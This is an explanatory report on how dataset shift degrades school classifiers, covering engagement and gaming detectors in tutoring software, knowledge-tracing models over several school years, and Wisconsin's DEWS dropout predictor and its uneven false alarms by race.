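# Dataset shift in classroom AI: why a classifier can fail with new students, and what that asks of teachers

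## What dataset shift is and why it reaches the classroom

Dataset shift, also called distribution shift, is any difference between the distribution of the data used to train a computer program and the distribution of the cases people later use it on. This report is about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories using patterns learned from labelled examples, called training data. Schools use classifiers to identify students at risk of dropping out, to detect when a student using tutoring software has stopped paying attention, and to estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay. Each of these tools was trained on data from particular students, in particular schools and years. With other students, it can make more errors or distribute its errors less fairly, even though nobody has changed its code.

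### Training, testing and what a test score covers

Suppose a district wants to predict which ninth-graders will leave school without a diploma. Its training data is a table with one row per former student. Some columns hold the inputs X (absences, grades, suspensions), and one holds the outcome Y (graduated or left). A learning algorithm searches a large family of possible rules for the one whose predictions f(X) have the lowest average loss over the training examples. A loss function measures how much a prediction differs from the recorded outcome. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

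That average makes the rule look more accurate than it is. In their guide for medical researchers, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain that a flexible rule can fit its training examples so closely that it fails on anyone else, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore set aside some labelled cases at random before training and measure the error only on those. Many repeat this several times with different splits and average the results, a method called cross-validation.

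A random split guards against overfitting but little else. The held-out students attended the same schools in the same years as the training students, and the same offices recorded their absences. A score of 92% on them is a fair forecast for similar students, but it does not show how accurate the classifier will be for different ones. Testing on a second dataset, collected elsewhere, is a better check, though Dockès and colleagues warn that separately collected datasets can lack the same kinds of people. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them. Something similar is probably true of students who are often absent or whose parents do not return consent forms.

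New data can differ from the original population even when researchers try to reproduce it. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, describes how researchers built new test sets for two standard collections of photographs, closely following the original procedures. The accuracy of leading models fell by 3% to 15% on these new sets, and neither sampling error nor any obvious change in the pictures explained the drop. Groh calls such models "brittle" outside their benchmarks, a word the US Department of Education also used in a 2023 report on AI in schools.

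### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) records how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. It has two factorisations:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, classify the shifts that can disrupt educational software by which probability distribution changes. P(X) is the spread of inputs among all students, and P(Y) is the share of students with each outcome. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for students with given inputs, and P(X|Y) is the spread of inputs among students who share an outcome.

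Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a dropout predictor trained on data from suburban schools might be used in a rural district where absences are more common. If a student with twelve absences and a C average is equally likely to drop out in both places, only the distribution of inputs has changed.

Under label shift, the proportion of cases in each category, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs within each category, P(X|Y), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning recommends this assumption when the category causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Suppose a dyslexia screening tool learned from clinic records in which half the children had dyslexia, and a school then uses it on a whole year group, where far fewer do. Dyslexic children make the same kinds of reading errors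 in both settings, but the base rate, the share of children who actually have dyslexia, is lower in the school.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now makes a given label more or less likely than before. This can happen when an authority redefines the category, as when a state raises the pass mark and a set of answers that used to count as proficient no longer does. It can also happen when the circumstances behind the input differ. If cancelled buses cause most of the absences in the rural district, twelve absences there are a weaker sign of trouble than twelve in the suburbs, and the earlier example involves concept shift as well as covariate shift. Lee and colleagues regard concept shift as perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a classifier is built to estimate.

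Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) argue in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three kinds. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) gives an example from school admissions, using models trained to predict admission to programmes that select by grades. In 2022, grades bunched at the top, with more than half of students in the highest tier, and the models failed badly on that year's applicants. The paper calls this a severe covariate shift but adds that covariate shift alone would not explain the failure. The programmes have a fixed number of seats, so a student's chance of admission depends on who else applies. When more students reach the top tier, each of them has a lower chance of admission, so the change in P(X) also changes P(Y|X).

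Groh objects to the whole classification, arguing that a shift between two distributions is only a symptom and that we should examine how people created, collected and curated the data. The objection has some force in schools, where someone who knows about the cancelled buses can anticipate a problem before anyone has two datasets to compare. The formulas are still useful because they show which corrections can work.

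### How the mix of students changes the error

Write p(x) for the share of training students who have inputs x, and q(x) for the share of new students who have them. Let e(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong about a student with inputs x. If P(Y|X) is the same in both populations, e(x) is too, and the expected error on each population is an average of the same quantities with different weights:

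expected error on students like the training students = Σ p(x) · e(x)

expected error on new students = Σ q(x) · e(x)

The sums run over all possible inputs. Under concept shift, e(x) also changes, so to calculate the new average we need new values of e(x), which we can't get from the old data.

If a tool correctly classifies 95% of students in group A and 70% of students in group B, its overall accuracy depends on the mix of students. In a school where B makes up 10% of students, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. In a school where B makes up 60%, it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, even though the tool is just as accurate within each group.

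For a student in group B, nothing has changed either. The tool was already wrong about three in ten such students in the school where it scored 92.5%, but the average did not show this. Such unequal errors can arise in the original population, without any dataset shift. One possible cause is that training minimises an average, so a group with a tenth of the examples has about a tenth of the influence on the rule. Another is that the recorded inputs are less informative about that group. Groh cites an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was under 1% for men with light skin and reached 35% for women with dark skin. The usual benchmarks concealed this difference because they were made up mostly of light-skinned faces.

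A school that asks for accuracy broken down by group can see the unequal errors before buying, and can then work out its own average from its enrolment. That average is reliable only if the students within each group resemble those in the test. If the school's group B consists of recent arrivals and the vendor's consisted of children born in the country, the school cannot rely on the 70%.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of datasets for studying shifts that occur in practice. It similarly separates changes in the proportions of familiar groups from moves to domains the training data never covered, such as a new hospital. Changed proportions are much easier to deal with.

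### Reweighting and where it fails

If the inputs have shifted and P(Y|X) has not, a simple correction exists. Multiply and divide each term of the new average by p(x):

Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training population in which each student counts q(x)/p(x) times. Students of a kind more common in the new school than in the training data count for more. Developers can weight the test cases this way to predict the error in the new school, or weight the training examples to learn a rule better suited to it. In both cases, they need only inputs from the new school, not known outcomes.

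Suppose the vendor tested the tool above on 1,000 students, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and it was wrong about 45 of the A students and 30 of the B students. For the school where B makes up 60%, each A student gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each B student a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted errors come to 20 + 180 = 200 in 1,000, so the accuracy is again 80%.

Weighting also magnifies chance errors. In the example, 100 B students now stand in for 600, so one chance mistake about a B student counts as six. The larger the weights, the more the result depends on a few people. If the vendor had tested no B students, p(x) would be zero and the weight would be undefined. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no weighting can adjust to match the sex ratio of the general population.

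With many inputs, nobody can count the shares directly. A common method is to train a second classifier to tell training students from new students, then convert its probabilities into weights. If the second classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly, they hardly overlap, and Dockès and colleagues take that as a sign that the original model will probably not work for the new students.

Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift, where the same inputs now go with different outcomes. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they don't reflect this change. Detecting the change requires the new students' outcomes as well as their inputs. Anyone who relies on reweighting must therefore assume that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, which is the assumption most in doubt when a tool moves to a different kind of school.

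Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, tried the method on Belgian pupils. Flemish 15-year-olds had taken an international test of financial literacy, but pupils in Wallonia had not. The researchers wanted to predict the missing Walloon scores with a model trained on the 5,675 Flemish pupils. They first checked the approach on mathematics and reading, because pupils in both regions had taken those tests. Their model predicts a score and a classifier predicts a category, but the weights work the same way in both. For mathematics, the typical error (root mean squared) on Walloon pupils was 51.6 points without weights and 52.4 with them, compared with 43.4 for a model trained on Walloon pupils. For reading, the weights raised the error more, from 52.1 to 57.9, compared with 47.6 for the Walloon-trained model.

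Part of the explanation, as just described, is that many Flemish pupils received weights so small that the model learned little from them. In simulations by the same researchers, weighting lowered the error only when the two populations differed most. When Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking among British adults from a sample with a different age profile, weighting helped a simple linear model but hurt a flexible one, which had already captured the relation for both young and old. A flexible model trained on varied data may therefore need no correction for covariate shift. But local data still helped in the Belgian study, where the model trained on Walloon pupils did better than either Flemish-trained model despite having fewer pupils to learn from.

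### Base rates, false alarms and four measures of error

Accuracy is a poor measure when the category is rare. If 5% of students drop out, a program that never flags anyone is right 95% of the time. Studies of school tools often use four other measures.

The false positive rate is the share of cases outside the category that the tool wrongly flags. For an AI-writing detector, it is the share of human-written essays that the tool labels as machine-written. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category. The two are easy to confuse, and label shift can change precision greatly while leaving the false positive rate unchanged.

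The table shows how a hypothetical tool that catches 90% of true cases and has a 5% false positive rate would perform in two schools of 2,000 students each.

| Base rate | True cases | Correctly flagged | Other students | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 600 | 540 | 1,400 | 70 | 540 of 610, about 89% |
| 5% | 100 | 90 | 1,900 | 95 | 90 of 185, about 49% |

In general, with base rate b, a share s of true cases caught and a false positive rate r:

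precision = s·b / (s·b + r·(1 − b))

A vendor's advertised false positive rate of 5% can be accurate at both schools. But a teacher who treats every flag as reliable will be wrong about one in nine flagged students at the first school and roughly half at the second.

AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pure label shift doesn't change AUC, because it depends only on how scores are distributed within each category. AUC would therefore be identical in the table's two schools, so it is useful for comparing models but not for judging how likely a flag is to be correct.

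A tool is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the students to whom it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Label shift destroys calibration, but the repair is easy. Dockès and colleagues note that Bayes' rule can adjust the predicted probabilities without retraining. The adjustment multiplies the predicted odds by the odds of the new base rate and divides by the odds of the old one. If nothing else differs, a student to whom the tool gives a 60% risk in a population with a base rate of 30% has a risk of about 16% in one with a base rate of 5%. The school has to supply the new base rate. It can take the rate for dropout from its own records, but it usually has no such record for AI-written essays.

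### Evidence from education data

For a long time researchers had little data for measuring dataset shift in schools. Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets for WILDS, ranging from tumour slides to wildlife photographs, but none came from education. They surveyed education and found substantial shifts, including essay scorers misled by length and grade predictions biased against some groups. They lacked standardised data, which they attributed partly to student privacy and partly to the proprietary nature of large standardised tests.

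TableShift, which followed in 2023, includes two education tasks among its fifteen. In the first, models predict whether a student's next answer in ASSISTments, a free tutoring platform for grades 3 to 12, will be correct. This task has 2.67 million observations, according to the TableShift website. When Gardner and colleagues trained models on some schools and tested them on others, accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower in the new schools. In the second task, models predict which colleges have low graduation rates, and they were 11.2 points less accurate on unfamiliar types of college. None of the 19 methods compared, several designed for robustness to shift, removed the gaps. The robust methods tended to narrow a gap by doing worse on familiar data.

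These numbers show how large a loss can be but not how often one occurs, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks that had a gap. They had also tried other splits, such as dividing sepsis data by hospital, which caused no loss in the model's performance. Koh and colleagues also left out several datasets in which a plausible shift caused little loss in performance. Across the TableShift tasks, the gap in accuracy tended to be larger when the share of positive cases changed more, and both education tasks were among the four where that share changed most.

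Time can have the same effect as a change of school. Lee and colleagues took five school years of records from an online learning platform, 2019–20 to 2023–24, and trained models to predict whether students would answer correctly. They tested each model on its own year and every later one, and all of them got worse. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, the oldest and simplest method, lost about 0.03 of AUC over four years, ending at 0.82. The model that was best in its own year started with an AUC of about 0.92 but lost about 0.17, which left it below Bayesian Knowledge Tracing.

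The researchers attribute the decline to concept shift, but their design cannot establish this, and they concede that it does not show how students' responses changed. The share of correct answers on the platform also fell over the period, from 73% to 66%. Pure label shift leaves AUC unchanged, so this fall alone cannot explain the decline, but a change in who used the platform, or for which lessons, might explain much of it.

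### Who knows what

To foresee any of these failures, someone has to compare the population in the training data with the students in the classroom. Groh suggests asking who is represented in the data, who labelled it, when and where it was collected, and why. A vendor can answer those questions for the training data if it kept good records and is willing to share them. It seldom knows that a particular school has just taken in forty children who are learning English, or that the ninth-grade team has changed how it records late work. The teacher knows both but has usually never seen a description of the training data. Estimating the ratio described above therefore requires both the vendor's knowledge of p(x) and the teacher's rough idea of q(x).

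## Engagement detectors in tutoring software, tried in new schools and later years

Mathematics tutoring software records each answer, each request for a hint and the time between them. An engagement detector is a classifier that uses these records to estimate whether a student is bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating at a given moment, or is "gaming the system", which means getting answers without learning the material. For example, a student might type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepts one, or click through the hints until the last one gives the answer. Developers use detectors to find lessons that don't hold students' attention and to make the software respond when a student disengages.

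### How a detector learns from clicks

The logs do not record boredom, so classroom observers supplied the labels for ASSISTments, the maths platform mentioned above. *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning* (Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. A trained observer watches one student for up to 20 seconds, records boredom, confusion, frustration or engaged concentration, and moves on to the next student in a set order. A program then summarises what the student did in ASSISTments during those 20 seconds as 92 numbers, such as the hints requested, the time spent and the share of correct answers. From many such pairs of labels and summaries, a learning algorithm derives a rule that separates, say, concentration from the other states. The platform can then apply the rule to students whom nobody has observed.

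These detectors are not very accurate. D'Mello and Jensen, in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, describe a set that Pardos, Baker and colleagues trained on data from 229 ASSISTments students. On a measure similar to AUC, the set scored 0.63 to 0.68 for emotional states and about 0.8 for gaming and off-task behaviour. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, obtained AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74 for emotional states in MATHia, Carnegie Learning's maths tutor. The lowest, 0.65 for confusion, means that the detector ranks a moment of confusion above one without confusion only about two times in three. Even these figures may be too high, because researchers commonly drop the cases in which the observer could not tell what the student was feeling, and a detector in daily use has to score those as well.

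Errors of this size matter less when someone averages over many moments. Pardos and colleagues ran their detectors on the logs of 1,393 earlier students and found correlations of up to 0.45 with standardised test scores. But averaging doesn't help a teacher who wants to know whether one student is bored right now.

### Urban, suburban and rural students

Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, tested whether such detectors still work for students from a different kind of place. Their data came from urban, suburban and rural students in the northeastern United States who used ASSISTments for middle-school maths. For each of four emotional states, they trained detectors on students mainly from one group and tested them on the others. The detectors did not generalise, even within this one region. Detectors trained on all three groups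 generalised better than those trained on one, but they still worked better across urban and suburban students than for rural students.

The comparison involves few schools. According to Karumbaiah and colleagues, who later used the same data, the urban part has 755 observations of 222 students in a single school. The suburban part has 1,772 observations of 153 students in three schools, but about 1,600 of those observations come from one school. Any difference between "urban" and "suburban" students is therefore mostly a difference between two schools, and could reflect their teachers or how they used the software. Karumbaiah and colleagues left out the three rural schools because of data quality problems that they do not describe. If the rural labels or logs were faulty, any detector would do badly on them, so part of the rural result may have nothing to do with rural students.

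Karumbaiah and colleagues repeated the urban and suburban comparison for engaged concentration alone. They used logistic regression, a simple model, and averaged the AUC over 100 random splits of the students.

| Trained on | AUC on suburban students | AUC on urban students |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban students | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| Urban students | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| Both | 0.652 | 0.638 |

The model trained on suburban students did as well on urban students as the model trained on urban students. The urban model scored 0.045 lower on suburban students than the suburban model did. Training on the combined groups gave the best result for suburban students and the worst for urban students, so more varied training data did not help everyone.

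The base rates differed far more than the AUCs. Observers recorded concentration in 94% of suburban observations and 56% of urban ones. Only about 110 suburban observations showed any other state, too few to support a firm conclusion about an AUC difference of 0.045. The difference in base rates is a label shift, so the predicted probabilities need correcting. If only the base rate has changed, a 90% chance of concentration from the suburban model should be about 43% at the urban school. A teacher there who relied on the uncorrected probabilities would greatly overestimate how many students were concentrating.

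### Algebra Nation and its 69,174 students

Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019), in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, found that detectors transferred much better. They used a school year of logs from 69,174 students on Algebra Nation, an online maths platform. They grouped the students into clusters by demographics and typical platform use, then trained detectors on one cluster and tested them on the others. The detectors did about as well on the other clusters as on their own. Separate detectors for each cluster did only slightly better than one trained on all the students.

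In *Time to Scale*, Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello (2019) had already built detectors using the same students' 133,966 reports of 18 states, including boredom, confusion and curiosity, as labels. According to D'Mello and Jensen, the detectors used 22 general features, such as watching a video, pausing it or taking a quiz, measured over the five minutes before each report. The correlation between predicted and reported feelings ranged from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness, with a mean of 0.25. Detectors trained on algebra students also generalised to 28,458 geometry students on the same platform.

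### Possible reasons for the difference

One possible reason is sample size. In simulations, Jensen and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 1,500 examples were so unstable that it was hard to tell how well they generalised. The urban school in the ASSISTments data had about half that many observations. The threshold may be different for labels from observers, but some of the failures Ocumpaugh and colleagues found could be noise.

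Still, a large sample does not guarantee transfer. The ASSISTments task in TableShift, which involves predicting correct answers, not feelings, has millions of observations, yet models lost 34.5 percentage points of accuracy in the ten schools that Gardner and colleagues held out of training. The standard error of that gap is about one point, so chance cannot explain it. Label shift, a change in the share of positive cases, probably accounts for much of the loss. Across TableShift's tasks and models, this change and accuracy on familiar data together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data. But the benchmark does not isolate the effect of each type of shift.

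The two engagement studies also formed their groups differently. In the ASSISTments data, a new group meant new schools, with different teachers and classroom routines. Jensen and colleagues clustered students by individual characteristics, so students from the same school, or even the same class, may have appeared in both training and testing. Clustering by platform use also makes the groups differ in their inputs, so the study mainly tests covariate shift. It is a weaker test of concept shift, because the same clicks might mean the same thing in every cluster but something else in an unfamiliar school. Holding out whole schools from the Algebra Nation data would test concept shift more directly.

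Labels may also be a source of shift. Observers infer feelings from outward signs, and students in one school may hide boredom better than students in another. The same clicks would then get different labels, a concept shift caused by the labelling. Self-reports avoid this problem, but they depend on what each student means by "frustrated" and what they are willing to admit. *Says Who?*, a study that collected both kinds of label from middle-school students, notes that researchers had seldom compared the two.

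Detectors trained on observer labels can still transfer. D'Mello and Jensen describe some that used such labels with video of 137 students playing a physics game. These generalised across days, class periods, genders and ethnicities, though that list does not include new schools. They worked only when the software could find a face, which was 65% of the time. EU law now largely forbids inferring students' emotions from their faces. Nasiar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ashwin and Biswas in which other facial-recognition detectors misclassified students with darker skin more often.

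Finally, the Algebra Nation detectors may have had little accuracy to lose. With 22 general features and an average correlation of 0.25, they probably captured only broad patterns that most students share. The 92 features in the ASSISTments data are more detailed, so a model could fit one school's habits more closely. The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate which difference explains the results.

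A detector that performs similarly across large clusters may also still work less well for smaller groups. Nasiar and colleagues asked MATHia students to complete twenty statements about who they were, then compared the detectors' accuracy across students who mentioned different identities. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for students who described themselves as boys and 0.62 for those who described themselves as girls. For students who named a particular West African nationality, it was 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.66 for students who named other backgrounds. All the students came from several classes in one small city, and the detector had been trained on data from their classmates, so using it in a new place did not cause these differences. But the analysis covered only 95 students, and the researchers present the gaps as reasons to test larger samples, not as proof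 of bias.

### Using old data to start in a new school

A developer who expects a detector to fail in a new school can send observers there, but their time is expensive. Karumbaiah and colleagues tested whether labels from other schools could reduce the work. They started with a model trained on old observations, then added observations from the new school one at a time and retrained the model after each. They compared three ways of choosing the next observation:

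- uncertainty sampling, which picks the case the current model is least sure about
- a method called L-MMSE, which roughly picks the case least like those already labelled
- random choice

Adding urban data helped the models in suburban schools start about 0.02 higher in AUC and, with random selection, finish at 0.62 instead of 0.58. Suburban data helped in the urban school only at first. The model started at 0.625 instead of 0.605 but then hardly improved, and after about a dozen local observations a model without the suburban data overtook it. The researchers suspect that the 1,772 suburban observations outweighed the few new ones. When the schools differ in kind, they advise using the right amount of old data, which is often small.

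The worst result came from using data from one suburban school to start a model for another. Karumbaiah and colleagues treated the largest suburban school as the new one and started with 68 observations from one of the other two. With uncertainty sampling or random choice, a model started on data from one of these schools soon matched a model started on local data. Starting with data from the other school lowered the AUC by about 0.30, and the model was still worse than guessing at the end. Knowing that both schools were suburban therefore did little to help predict transfer. But the small number of observations could again be part of the explanation. If 94% of 68 observations show concentration, only about four show anything else, and a model can learn very little from four examples.

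### A gaming detector sixteen years later

Detectors can also stay in use long after the students they learned from have left school. Levin, Baker and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* that developers seldom retrain gaming detectors because new labels are expensive. To see whether this is safe, they compared data from MATHia collected in 2005, when it was called Cognitive Tutor, and in 2021. The older dataset had 18,737 labelled clips, or short stretches of log, from algebra students, and the newer one had 594 clips. People followed the same procedure for both datasets, reading the clips and marking those that showed gaming.

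The researchers trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and is close to the method of the original detector, published in 2008. Random forest and XGBoost each combine many such trees. When training and test data came from the same period, the researchers tested each model on students it had not learned from. The table gives each model's AUC.

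| Trained on | Tested on | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2005 | 0.736 | 0.784 | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 0.738 | 0.929 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| 2005 | 2021 | 0.716 | 0.509 | 0.398 | 0.333 |

Within each period, random forest and XGBoost did better than the decision tree. Across the sixteen years, only the decision tree still worked. Random forest was no better than guessing, and the other two were worse than guessing because they tended to give gaming clips lower scores than other clips.

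The most likely explanation involves how the software recorded mistakes. It separates known errors, such as common misconceptions, which may be honest mistakes, from all other wrong answers, which may be guesses. The list of known errors changed over the years, so the same wrong answer could fall into one category in 2005 and the other in 2021. The XGBoost model trained on the 2005 data relied heavily on these categories. The decision tree also used them, but relied on a wider range of features. By 2021, students also had to wait a few seconds between hints, and the software no longer counted a request for a first hint as a wrong answer.

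This looks like concept shift, since the same inputs came to indicate different behaviour. Label shift is an unlikely cause, because gaming was about as common in the new clips (5.2%) as in the old ones (5.5%). But students, teachers and lessons changed over the same years, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which change made the detector perform worse. They suggest labelling clips from just before and just after a redesign to isolate its effect.

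Only 31 of the 2021 clips showed gaming, so the decision tree's AUC of 0.716 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, which makes its success less certain. A random forest trained on a few hundred clips from 2021 reached 0.929, well above every model trained on the 18,737 old clips. For a developer who can pay for a few hundred new labels, the study supports retraining more strongly than choosing an older algorithm.

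### Knowledge tracing over five school years

Levin and colleagues warned that newer, more flexible algorithms may lose accuracy faster. The five-year study by Lee and colleagues provides a further test of that idea by comparing knowledge-tracing models, which use a student's past answers to estimate what the student has mastered and predict the next answer. The models differ enormously in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The table gives each model's AUC in the training year and its average yearly change, both from a line that the researchers fitted to their results. SAKT is a neural network with two versions, one that tracks skills and one that tracks individual exercises.

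| Model | Parameters | AUC in training year | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Factors Analysis | 1,208 | 0.73 | −0.015 |
| Bayesian Knowledge Tracing | 2,012 | 0.84 | −0.010 |
| SAKT, by skill | 262,982 | 0.88 | −0.028 |
| Deep Knowledge Tracing | 734,026 | 0.74 | −0.020 |
| SAKT, by exercise | 12,400,658 | 0.92 | −0.049 |

The two simplest models declined the least, but size does not explain the differences among the others, since Deep Knowledge Tracing has almost three times as many parameters as the skill version of SAKT and declined more slowly. Lee and colleagues attribute SAKT's faster decline to attention, a mechanism in both of its versions that can link an answer to much earlier ones. These long-range patterns may depend on the order of topics in a curriculum, which can change from year to year. Two models are weak evidence for this explanation, and tree-based gaming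 detectors also failed, though they have no attention mechanism. The exercise version of SAKT may also have suffered because what it learns about particular exercises is less useful when teachers assign different ones. Its steepest decline came in the first year.

The students changed as well. The data covers 228,207 students in 2019–20, 437,500 in the following pandemic year and only 50,896 in 2023–24. The researchers drew equal numbers of assignments from each year, which evens out the amount of data but not the mix of students. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that Bayesian Knowledge Tracing was generally stable from year to year, but that large, sudden changes in the student population could harm it. The change in students makes it more plausible that covariate shift caused part of the decline. The researchers' advice to retrain the complex models every two or three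 years, or to use a simpler one if that is not possible, applies either way.

### New topics, other platforms and language models

*A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) examines another kind of change, the cold-start problem, in which a student begins a new skill and has no record on it yet. In ASSISTments data from 2009, neural networks had outperformed simpler models partly because they predicted better at this stage. The same pattern appeared in data from 2019 to 2024. On a student's first attempt at a skill, two neural networks had AUCs of about 0.63, while Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Performance Factors Analysis were at about 0.49, no better than guessing. By the eighth attempt, all four were between 0.74 and 0.76. The researchers trained every model afresh on the newer data, so the study confirms the earlier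 finding about these types of model but does not show that a model trained on old data still works.

Accuracy also depended on the type of problem. Deep Knowledge Tracing had an AUC of 0.81 on fill-in-the-blank problems and 0.70 on multiple-choice problems with one correct answer. If a teacher assigns mostly multiple choice, the model's predictions for that class will probably be worse than its predictions overall, even if the students are just like those in the training data.

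Moving a detector to another platform changes the log data it reads. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which how well gaming detectors transferred depended on the design of the platforms and on how the researchers had built the model. They also cite studies of four detectors, based on large language models, that look for signs of self-regulated learning, such as planning or checking one's own work, in what students say while thinking aloud. These detectors transferred well across platforms and languages but less well across subjects. One reason may be that students' words depend less on a platform's buttons and error categories than click logs do, though what students say while planning still depends on the subject. Students rarely think aloud in ordinary lessons, so these results do not solve the problem for detectors that rely on clicks.

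Zhang and colleagues describe the research on transfer as individual cases, each limited to a few models and contexts, and call for systematic testing. Privacy is a major obstacle, because platforms often release student data years late or not at all. SafeInsights, a research service still under development when they wrote, is meant to let researchers send analysis code to a platform and receive only summary results. Researchers could then test the same detector on many groups of students without seeing any student's records.

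## Dropout predictions in Wisconsin schools and US colleges

A dropout prediction takes years to check, while an observer can check an engagement detector within the hour because it estimates what a student is doing now. By the time a school knows who graduated, it is making predictions about much younger students, and the tests and school rules may have changed. Wisconsin launched its statewide Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 and withdrew it in October 2023.

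### How DEWS scored students

DEWS used the previous year's records to give students in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of graduating within four years of entering high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists attendance, days lost to suspension or expulsion, moves between schools or districts, and state test results in English and mathematics as inputs. DEWS also used the student's school and some demographic facts. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists all of the more than 40 inputs, including race, gender, disability, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, and facts about the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the share of students who are not White. The department's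 leaflet for schools, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, names only attendance, discipline, moves and test results, so a teacher who relied on it would not have known that race was an input.

Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and the department compared the resulting range with a threshold of 78.5. It rated students high risk if their whole range was below the threshold, low risk if it was all above, and moderate risk otherwise. Schools could choose a different threshold.

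The department told schools to treat a flag like a "check engine" light, a reason to look more closely. It advised them to combine the flag with current grades, behaviour and attendance, then offer more intensive support to the students who needed it most. This advice mattered because DEWS itself used no course grades. In practice, according to Perdomo and colleagues, high-school counsellors mainly used the scores to sort incoming ninth-graders, and about two-thirds of districts logged on in a typical year.

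### How often the predictions were right

Perdomo and colleagues compared eighth-grade predictions with what later happened to about 215,000 students in four cohorts. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Late or non-graduates per 1,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | nearly 97% | about 25 |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% | about 10 |
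| High | 11% | under 70% | about 33 |

The labels clearly separate students by risk, but about 70% of the students labelled high risk graduated on time. The high-risk label also missed about half of the students who did not graduate on time. The high-risk and moderate-risk labels together caught roughly six in ten of them, close to the "over 6 in 10" in the department's leaflet.

The AUC was 0.80. The developer's own paper, Knowles (2015), *Of Needles and Haystacks*, had called the predictions highly accurate, and Perdomo and colleagues report its early AUC estimate as 0.86. Dataset shift over time could explain the drop. The department retrained the models every year, but the training data was always old because it could include only students whose graduation date had passed. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade between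 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The inputs changed too. The state introduced a new exam, and adding its results in 2016–17 widened the margins of error and moved more students into the moderate category. In spring 2020 schools closed and nobody took the exam. The department used older results instead, so the scores for 2020–21 eighth-graders were based on their sixth-grade tests instead of the usual seventh-grade ones. Treating a sixth-grade result as a seventh-grade one changes what the input means, which is a form of concept shift.

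The scores were also badly calibrated. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of closely similar earlier students had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that students graduated much more often than their scores implied. Among White students with a score of about 35, for example, around 80% graduated on time. A rise in the state's graduation rate cannot explain an error this large, because by the odds correction described earlier, the rate would have had to climb from about 55% to 90% between the training years and the years of use. The error probably came from how the models produced their scores, though Perdomo and colleagues do not identify the cause.

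### False alarms by race

In April 2023 the news site The Markup published *False Alarm*, an investigation by Todd Feathers. It reported that when DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, close to the figure in the table. It also revealed a 2021 internal review in which the department found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students.

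"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of flagged students who graduate or the share of graduates who had been flagged, which is the false positive rate. The second reading fits the other evidence better. Perdomo and colleagues found that White students were more likely to graduate than students of other races with the same score, so a flag on a White student was, if anything, more often wrong.

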